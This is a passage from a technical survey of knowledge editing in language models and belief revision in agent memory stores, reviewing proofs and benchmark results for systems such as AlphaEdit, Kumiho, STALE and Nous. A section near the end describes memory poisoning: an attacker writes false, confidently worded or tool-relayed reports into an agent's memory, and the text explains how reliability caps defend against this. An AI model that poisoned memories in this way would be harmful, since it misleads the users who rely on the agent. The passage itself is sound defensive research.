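Liu, Liu and colleagues prove different bounds on the size of the weights. Without protection for earlier edits, the size can grow in proportion to the number of edits. With the usual protection, it can grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Their own method keeps it below a fixed limit. The proofs assume that the keys and the required changes in value also stay below fixed limits, which is false when the feedback loop occurs. Their method avoids the loop by calculating all keys and required changes from the original weights.

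They tested it with 10,000 single edits on each of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, edit success on CounterFact fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Only about half the edits carried over to reworded questions. The bound on the weights does not prevent such gradual losses.

Other studies have found further ways to delay the breakdown:

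- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports on UltraEdit and RLEdit, which rescale each edit using statistics from earlier ones. In a run of 20,000 edits in 200 groups, early edits could make later ones more stable. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed immediately.
- *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the loss of general abilities to changes in the directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Filtering out those changes helped to preserve both the edits and the model's other abilities.
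- *MEMOIR* (2025) keeps its changes separate from the original weights. After 15,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-3, it gave the right answer to 87% of the original questions and 78% of reworded ones, while AlphaEdit managed 2% of each.

Most of these long runs use false or artificial facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), Thede, Roth and colleagues built a more realistic test with over 500,000 question-answer pairs from actual changes to Wikidata.

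Stability does not solve the problem of implied facts either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested models on multi-step questions after a sequence of edits. AlphaEdit's accuracy fell from about 16% to almost zero after 3,000 edits. Accuracy with norm anchoring was stable but low, at 16.7% after the first 100 edits and 17.5% after 3,000.

### Does the order of the edits matter?

Few studies of weight editing test whether the order of edits matters. *LEMoE* (2024), an early exception, shuffled the same 100 or 1,000 edits and applied them in ten groups, using small trainable modules added to a model. Performance varied by more than 20 points depending on the order.

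Liu, Zhu and colleagues sorted 4,000 edits by difficulty. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit scored 82.8 if it had started with the easy ones and 54.7 if it had started with the hard ones. With norm anchoring, the scores were 84.9 and 87.7. The two runs had made different edits by then, so this comparison can't separate the effect of order from that of difficulty. After all 4,000 edits, AlphaEdit with norm anchoring scored between 82.0 and 83.8 in the three orders they tried. These similar averages don't show that order has no effect, since each run may have lost different facts.

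Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, erased pairs of facts in both orders from three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, then compared the resulting weights. For two Paris landmarks, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, the difference between the two final sets of weights was 81 to 100% as large as the combined edit. For the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, it was 47 to 68%. As in the two-weight layer, edits with more overlap interfered more.

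The order also affected facts that nobody had tried to erase. In one model, erasing the facts about the two Paris landmarks left the correct answer about the Colosseum with a probability per token of about 43% in one order and about 0.15% in the other. Erased facts could also partly return after later edits. In the smallest model, the probability per token of the answer about the Eiffel Tower was 95% before any editing, about 0.01% after it was erased, and 0.8% after two unrelated erasures. These are single runs on very small models with six facts, but they are enough to refute a general claim that such edits can be applied in any order with the same result.

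Exact order-independence can be guaranteed under stricter conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that, after every edit, their method produces the same weights as a calculation that uses all the edits so far at once. That calculation depends only on two sums over the edits, so their order makes no difference, as under the +x rule. The guarantee requires exact arithmetic, keys and required changes that stay fixed, and either a single edited layer or several layers edited independently.

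In return, the method makes edits inexact, as the two-weight layer shows. Suppose the layer's old contents are the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with an output of 0, and each new fact counts 100 times as much as an old one. Applying edits A and B in either order then gives weights of about (0.98, −0.73). The outputs are 0.98 and 0.01, both close to their targets.

If two edits instead set the output for the key (1, 0) to 1 and to 0, the output settles at about 0.5, regardless of their order. This is a poor result when the newer edit corrects the older one. For the correction to take full effect, the editor has to subtract the outdated edit from both sums, which requires a record of past edits outside the weights.

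## What has been proved and tested about agent memory stores

A program can easily overwrite a record in a memory store. The hard part is knowing which records to change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. If the user then asks for help planning the week's commute, the assistant has to get five steps right:

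1. **Extraction.** It turns the new message into a record, such as "leg: broken".
2. **Matching.** It finds the older records that the new one affects, including "commute: bicycle".
3. **Replacement.** It decides whether to keep, change or retire those records.
4. **Retrieval.** When the user asks about the commute, it copies the relevant records into the prompt.
5. **Action.** It suggests a bus, not a cycle route.

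A program can carry out the third step by a fixed rule, so proofs about memory stores usually cover that step. A language model normally handles the first and last steps, and often the second. An error in any of these can produce a wrong result even when the replacement rule is perfect. For example, *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory agent that read a passage placing Voltaire in the 18th century but recorded him as belonging to the 17th. Any rule that then kept the store consistent would have preserved the mistake.

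### One value per field

The simplest replacement rule gives each field one value. Writing "city: Portland" overwrites "city: Seattle", so the store can never contain both.

This rule satisfies the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates if each report sets a single field, different values of a field are incompatible, and different fields are unrelated. For example, writing "Seattle" and then "Portland" to a field has the same result as writing "Portland" alone, as C2 requires, and the other three postulates can be checked in the same way. Under these conditions, the order of the reports matters only within a field, where the latest value replaces earlier ones.

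But the rule cannot detect a conflict between fields. A store can contain both "leg: broken" and "commute: bicycle", since neither field has two values. The rule also doesn't help if the language model creates two fields for the same thing. If the model writes "city: Seattle" in one session and "home town: Portland" in another, the store keeps both entries even if they directly contradict each other.

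### The cost of checking a richer store

To find conflicts between fields, the agent needs rules that connect them. It can then check whether its records and rules can all be true at once.

Comparing records two at a time can miss contradictions. Suppose a store contains "the user eats no meat on weekdays", "the dinner is on Tuesday" and "the user will eat steak at the dinner". Any two of these are compatible, but the three together are contradictory. A store with 1,000 records has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and some contradictions involve larger groups.

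Checking whether sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" can all be true together is the satisfiability problem. It is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) notes that deciding whether two arbitrary sentences are equivalent is co-NP-complete, which also suggests that no fast general method exists. It adds that computing all the consequences of a set of sentences takes exponential time.

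These are worst cases, and restricting the rules can avoid them. If every rule has the form "these facts imply another" or "these facts cannot all be true", a program can check the whole store in time proportional to its size. "Nobody with a broken leg cycles to work" is one such rule. For a personal assistant, the bigger obstacle is probably that nobody has written down all the rules of everyday life.

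A consistency check also doesn't determine which record to drop, and some richer languages make that choice harder. Park reports that Flouris and colleagues proved in 2005 that the AGM revision postulates cannot hold in description logics such as those behind OWL, a standard language for describing categories and their relationships.

### Kumiho's versioned graph

Park's system, Kumiho, stores memories in a graph and never overwrites them. Each item has numbered versions, and a movable tag marks the current one. The agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions.

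In Park's main example, an agent has chosen an earth-tone palette because the user prefers warm colours. The user then says, "Actually, I prefer cool tones now." The agent adds a new version of the colour preference, links it to the old one with an edge marked "supersedes", and moves the tag. The old version stays in the graph, so an operator can look up the agent's earlier belief or move the tag back.

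An edge links the palette to the colour preference it depends on. Kumiho can follow such edges to list the decisions that may need review. The palette stays unchanged until the agent revises it, and Kumiho can find it only if the agent recorded the dependency.

### Which postulates Kumiho satisfies

Park adapts the AGM postulates to belief bases and adds two postulates by Sven Ove Hansson, Relevance and Core-Retainment. Under these two, an agent that withdraws a belief may remove another belief only if it helps to imply the withdrawn one. The last column of the table gives an assessment of each argument.

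| Requirement | Status according to Park | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Proved | Holds, because the new version contains the input |
| Inclusion | Proved | Holds for stored sentences |
| Vacuity | Proved | Fails in the colour example |
| Consistency | Proved | Holds for simple facts, but excludes almost nothing |
| Extensionality | Proved | Holds for simple facts, but not for different wordings of one fact |
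| Relevance and Core-Retainment | Proved | Hold if each version contains one belief |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Argued, not proved | Open |
| Darwiche and Pearl's C1 to C4 | Not on Park's list | No general proof |

Kumiho violates Vacuity because the logic treats each combination of item, field and value as a separate fact that neither implies nor excludes any other. "The colour preference is warm" and "the colour preference is cool" are therefore compatible, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep the old preference when it adds the new one, but Kumiho drops the old one. Park's proof assumes that the tag need not move when the input is compatible with the old beliefs, but under the definition of revision, the tag always moves.

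Kumiho's behavior here is sensible, and the flaw is in the formal description. That flaw also makes the Consistency result very weak, because a store that kept both preferences would still satisfy Consistency. A rule that each field has only one value would fix the example, but Park lists a rule of this kind among the things the logic cannot express. Adding it would also require reworking the proofs that treat all facts as independent.

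The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment have a different gap. When the agent withdraws a belief, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version that contains it. If one version contains both "prefers cool tones" and "likes oak furniture", withdrawing the first removes the second as well. Park concedes that the second belief does not imply the first, but argues that storing them together connects them closely enough. That connection does not satisfy the postulates. Park also describes an option that stores one belief per item. Both postulates then hold, because only the withdrawn belief is removed.

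Park acknowledges that the last two AGM postulates remain unproved. Proving them would require something like a plausibility order, and Park considers ranking beliefs by how recent they are, how many other beliefs depend on them, or how confident a language model is in them. None of these rankings is clearly right for every kind of belief. The newest statement should probably take priority for a colour preference, but the number of supporting sources matters more for a technical fact.

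On repeated revision, Park says only that the chain of versions corresponds to Darwiche and Pearl's framework. But a record of past beliefs does not determine how the agent will respond to the next report. The argument for a table with one value per field also applies to versions that hold a single value, but no similar argument is available for more complex records.

### Where the proofs stop

Park states that the formal analysis begins after the language model has written its facts into the graph. The model chooses the item's name and the record's wording, and usually also which existing item to revise. If it files the new colour preference under "design taste", the old preference remains current under its original name, and the belief base contains both even though every write followed the rules.

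The proofs also don't cover which facts the model later reads. Kumiho searches by keywords and by similarity of meaning, so the facts that reach the prompt depend on how the agent words its query. The model may also fail to use the right fact when it is in the prompt.

While running, Kumiho does not check whether the implications of its records are consistent. Skipping this check keeps writes fast, with only a few operations per revision. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios for the postulates, but the colour example refutes Vacuity as Park states it.

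### Kumiho's benchmark results

Park also tested Kumiho on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that run over as many as 35 sessions. Across 1,986 questions, Kumiho averaged 0.565 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Some of these are trick questions that a system should refuse to answer, and Kumiho refused 97.5% of them. Many other studies use only the 1,540 questions that aren't trick questions. If Park's average gives correct refusals full marks, Kumiho scored about 0.45 on those 1,540.

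On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system remembers constraints that aren't stated in the question, Kumiho scored 93.3% on 401 questions. When the benchmark's developers repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s. The best published baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.7%.

These strong results are not evidence for the postulates, because Park attributes them to three other features: storing guesses about future situations in which a memory might matter, keeping details of causes and events in summaries, and using a language model to rank search results. Using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the answers also raised the LoCoMo-Plus score from about 88% to 93.3%.

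The scoring method can affect a benchmark score as much as the memory does. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) scored the same LoCoMo answers twice, and the average was 32.5 by word overlap but 60.0 when a language model judged whether the key facts matched. An independent audit that Singh cites found that a judge used in some LoCoMo comparisons accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same scoring method, questions and answering model.

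### How far to distrust a store after a conflict

A store can be out of date for some time before anyone corrects it. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do in the meantime. Suppose a user complains about an answer that relied on their stored city. That record may be the only wrong one, but if the user has moved, the records about commuting may be wrong too. The complaint alone does not show whether the agent should distrust one record or the whole store.

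RegimeCouncil is a small program that decides, for each question, whether to give the language model the stored record. When feedback arrives, it compares the quality of an answer that used the record with one that did not. It then combines two methods:

- The local method uses a record if doing so helped the last time feedback arrived about that record.
- The global method uses a record if stored records have helped overall in the last 32 cases with feedback, whichever records they were.

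RegimeCouncil follows the local method unless the global one would have done better over the last eight cases with feedback.

Kang and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much worse the agent does than if it had always made the best choice. They prove a lower limit for any agent that looks only at the current question and record and ignores past feedback:

average regret ≥ p · q · Δ

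Here p is the share of questions that give no clue whether the record is still valid. Among these questions, q is the share that fall in the rarer case, valid or outdated. Δ is the smallest loss, summed over both cases, that any one fixed choice can cause.

For example, suppose the questions give no clue about which records are outdated, 30% of the records are outdated, and each wrong choice loses one point. Always using the record is wrong 30% of the time and never using it is wrong 70%, so no policy that ignores feedback can average less than 0.3 points of regret. A more capable language model does not help, because the missing information isn't in its input.

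An agent that learns from feedback can do better. For the local method, Kang and colleagues prove that

average regret ≤ (S + K) · m / T

where K is the number of stored facts, S is the number of times any of them becomes outdated or valid again, and T is the number of questions. The number m is the most questions about any one fact that can arrive while the agent waits for feedback. With 16 facts that come up in rotation, 20 changes, and feedback after at most 16 questions, m is 1 and the total regret is at most 36. Over 1,000 questions, that averages 0.036.

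This guarantee covers only the local method and assumes that all feedback arrives within a known time and correctly shows whether the record helped. Kang and colleagues prove that each method can do much worse than the other on some sequences. They also prove that the combined program switches methods soon after eight cases in a row favour the other one. If feedback takes up to 16 questions to arrive, the switch takes at most 24. They do not prove a limit on the combined program's regret.

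In tests with GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combination beat the better of the two methods in all 30 settings. Overall accuracy rose modestly, by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points in the four main runs. The ability to switch mattered most when many facts became outdated together. In one such test, the combination correctly answered 94.2% of the questions on which the methods disagreed. A version that used the global method only when the local one had no clear evidence correctly answered 66.3%.

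Slow feedback can reverse the advantage. With 16 facts and feedback delayed by 96 questions, the standard version was 24.4 points worse than the better single method on the questions where they disagreed. A variant that uses the global method when it has no clear evidence about a fact was 6.2 points better.

### When a new fact silently cancels an old one

RegimeCouncil needs feedback to detect that a record has lapsed. Chao and colleagues test whether an assistant can infer this from the conversation. Their benchmark, STALE, has 400 scenarios in which a later message invalidates an earlier memory without saying so. Other conversations surround the two messages, bringing the total to as many as 150,000 tokens.

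In some scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. A user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland, for example. In the others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when the broken leg rules out cycling. There are three questions per scenario, 1,200 in all:

- **Recognising the change:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Rejecting a false premise:** since the user cycles every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
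- **Acting on the change:** can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows some of the scores in per cent. In each pair, the first number is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes that affect another attribute. The four systems in the lower half all use GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

| System | Recognising the change | Rejecting a false premise | Acting on the change | Overall |
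|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
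| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. The gaps between columns are more informative than the totals because they show that a model can recognise a change without acting on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes to the same attribute when asked directly, but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact.

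Chao and colleagues traced the failures of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. When a new fact arrived, LightMem's search found the old one among its top three results 60.5% of the time. It then marked only 3.3% of these old records for an update, so most failures at this stage came from the update decision, not the search. When later asked direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new fact for 77.5% of them but answered 56.1% of those wrongly. When the question contained a false premise, it failed 99.0% of the time even with the new fact retrieved.

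CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' prototype, moves this decision to the moment a new fact arrives. It looks up old records in the fields the new fact changes and in fields the change might affect, along with the most similar records elsewhere. A language model then decides whether to keep each record, replace it, mark it outdated, or mark the current value as unknown. The assistant may rely only on records that are still active.

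This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains were large for recognising changes and rejecting false premises, and smaller for acting on changes, where CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so a system loses no points for discarding memories that are still valid. The experiments on withdrawn reasons showed that a system can score well on such a test by revising its beliefs too readily.

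In some of the conflicts, the new information also makes the old record unlikely without logically ruling it out. In one scenario, a user who is accustomed to the pace of life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday. A cautious assistant might reasonably ask before changing the record.

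### Memories with probabilities

One remedy is to store several possible conclusions and how well the evidence supports each. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that keeps timing out. An ordinary memory might record "the service has failed", and the agent would then avoid the service and never discover that it was only limiting the number of requests. The paper's system, BeliefMem, keeps both explanations.

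Each explanation has a score p between 0 and 1. When a report supports it with strength s, the new score is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

with a maximum of 0.99. This rule alone gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in. But when a report supports a rival explanation, BeliefMem reduces the score to 0.25, and this makes the order matter.

Suppose every report BeliefMem receives has a strength of 0.8. Two reports of a failure raise "failure" to 0.96. If a report of a request limit follows, "failure" falls to 0.25 and "request limit" starts at 0.8. If the request limit report comes before the two failure reports, "failure" ends at 0.96 and "request limit" at 0.25. When each report supports only one explanation, the explanation in the latest report always ranks first, even after a hundred reports to the contrary. BeliefMem's top choice therefore cannot converge to the true explanation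 if false reports keep arriving.

The lower-ranked explanations can still be useful because the agent can see and test them. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, BeliefMem succeeded on 59.9% of tasks when using half of its available memories, compared with 54.0% for the best rival. After Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a version that stored single conclusions. In a separate test on LoCoMo, the true conclusion had the highest score 87.7% of the time once evidence had accumulated, which is a good average but falls short of convergence to the truth.

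It is less clear how much the stored scores contribute. Replacing them with single conclusions lowered BeliefMem's F1 score on LoCoMo from 42.4 to 22.6. But Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 in Liao and colleagues' run and 41.0 in its official results. The drop may therefore be due more to how BeliefMem was stripped down than to the loss of alternatives. Liao and colleagues also warn that the stored scores are not calibrated probabilities.

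### When probabilities help

Singh's system, Nous, stores a probability for every value that has come up for each attribute, such as a person's employer, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. To test whether the updating was useful, Singh replaced it with a rule that treats the newest value as true. The simpler rule did just as well on 385 LoCoMo questions, scoring 72.5 to Nous's 69.6 when a language model judged the answers, and 36.3 to Nous's 36.8 by word overlap.

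According to Singh, this happened because LoCoMo rarely contains conflicting reports of different reliability, and Nous had been treating all reports as equally reliable. Singh therefore had a language model estimate reliability from wording, with "confirmed" counting for more than "I think". The table shows the percentage accuracy of several methods on 60 artificial scenarios with conflicting or outdated statements.

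| Method | Four ordinary types of scenario | Confident statements are false |
|---|---|---|
| Nous with estimated reliability | 100 | 0 |
| Newest value | 67 | 42 |
| Most frequent value | 46 | 50 |
| Language model reading every statement | 90 | 17 |

Nous did best when confident statements were usually true and worst when they were false. Singh built this pattern into the scenarios, so the results show that the method can work but not how often real conversations meet its conditions.

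Anyone who can write to the memory can word a false report confidently. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, the model rated their reliability at 0.96 on average. Nous therefore caps the reliability of each source's reports, however confidently they are worded. In a simulation, 50 false reports from a source capped at 0.2 never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted reports. The same false reports always overturned the belief in a memory that accepted the newest value, the most common value, or the most confidently worded value.

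The update formula explains why sending more false reports did not help the attacker. With two possible values, a report of reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). At 0.2, each false report divides those odds by 4, making the false value less likely. At 0.5, it has no effect. At 0.55, it multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and 50 such reports outweigh four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.9. Singh found that the protection held up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which is consistent with the formula. With three possible values, however, a report has no effect at a reliability of one third, so the maximum safe reliability depends on how many values are possible.

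The same limit also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent correct information through a source with a maximum of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An attacker can also pass a false report through a trusted tool, and if the report takes on the tool's reliability, the attack succeeds every time. To prevent this, the agent has to track where each piece of information originally came from, which Singh describes but has not built.

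### Checking each write and each belief

Yang and colleagues try to keep bad records from being written to memory. Their method, TrustMem, trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to manage a memory. During training, a second model checks whether each change to the memory includes the important new information, preserves valid old information, and adds nothing unsupported. Qwen3-4B receives a higher reward for changes that pass, and is also trained to prefer the best of several possible changes to the worst.

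A language model acting as judge found that, after training, 8.08% of the changes had missing information, 0.14% had damaged information and 0.01% had invented information. The lowest rates among the earlier systems were 1.7 to 4.8 times as high. Removing the checker's reward lowered the average score on a set of memory tasks from 66.3 to 58.7.

If errors are independent, an agent with a 0.14% error rate has about a 75% chance of damaging information at least once in 1,000 changes. Updating old records also remains difficult. On HaluMem, a benchmark that tests each stage of memory separately, TrustMem made 46.8% of the required updates correctly and missed 48.6%. Zep was correct slightly more often, at 47.3%.

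*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Progression of States, a system that checks the agent's whole picture of its current situation instead of individual memories. The system keeps a list of relevant objects, their conditions and their relationships, and of what the agent still has to find out or do. After each action, the agent drafts a new version. A checker looks for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has observed.

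The checker only reports possible problems. The agent then weighs them against the evidence and revises the draft before adopting it, so consistency still depends on the agent's judgement. A stricter design could use an ordinary program to reject simple contradictions, such as the microwave's two states, and leave only less obvious conflicts to a language model.

Progression of States also checks for goals that remain unmet over several steps while the agent makes no progress or keeps returning to the same view of the situation. If it finds a cycle, it prompts the agent to avoid the recurring step. This can break the kind of endless cycle that natural revision produces on the server, but it does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs will settle.

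Luo and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks, two with tasks to carry out and two with problems to diagnose. It had the best overall score on all four with each of three language models. The largest relative improvements over the best rival were 22.7% on ALFWorld and 37.9% on RCA-100, one of the diagnosis benchmarks.
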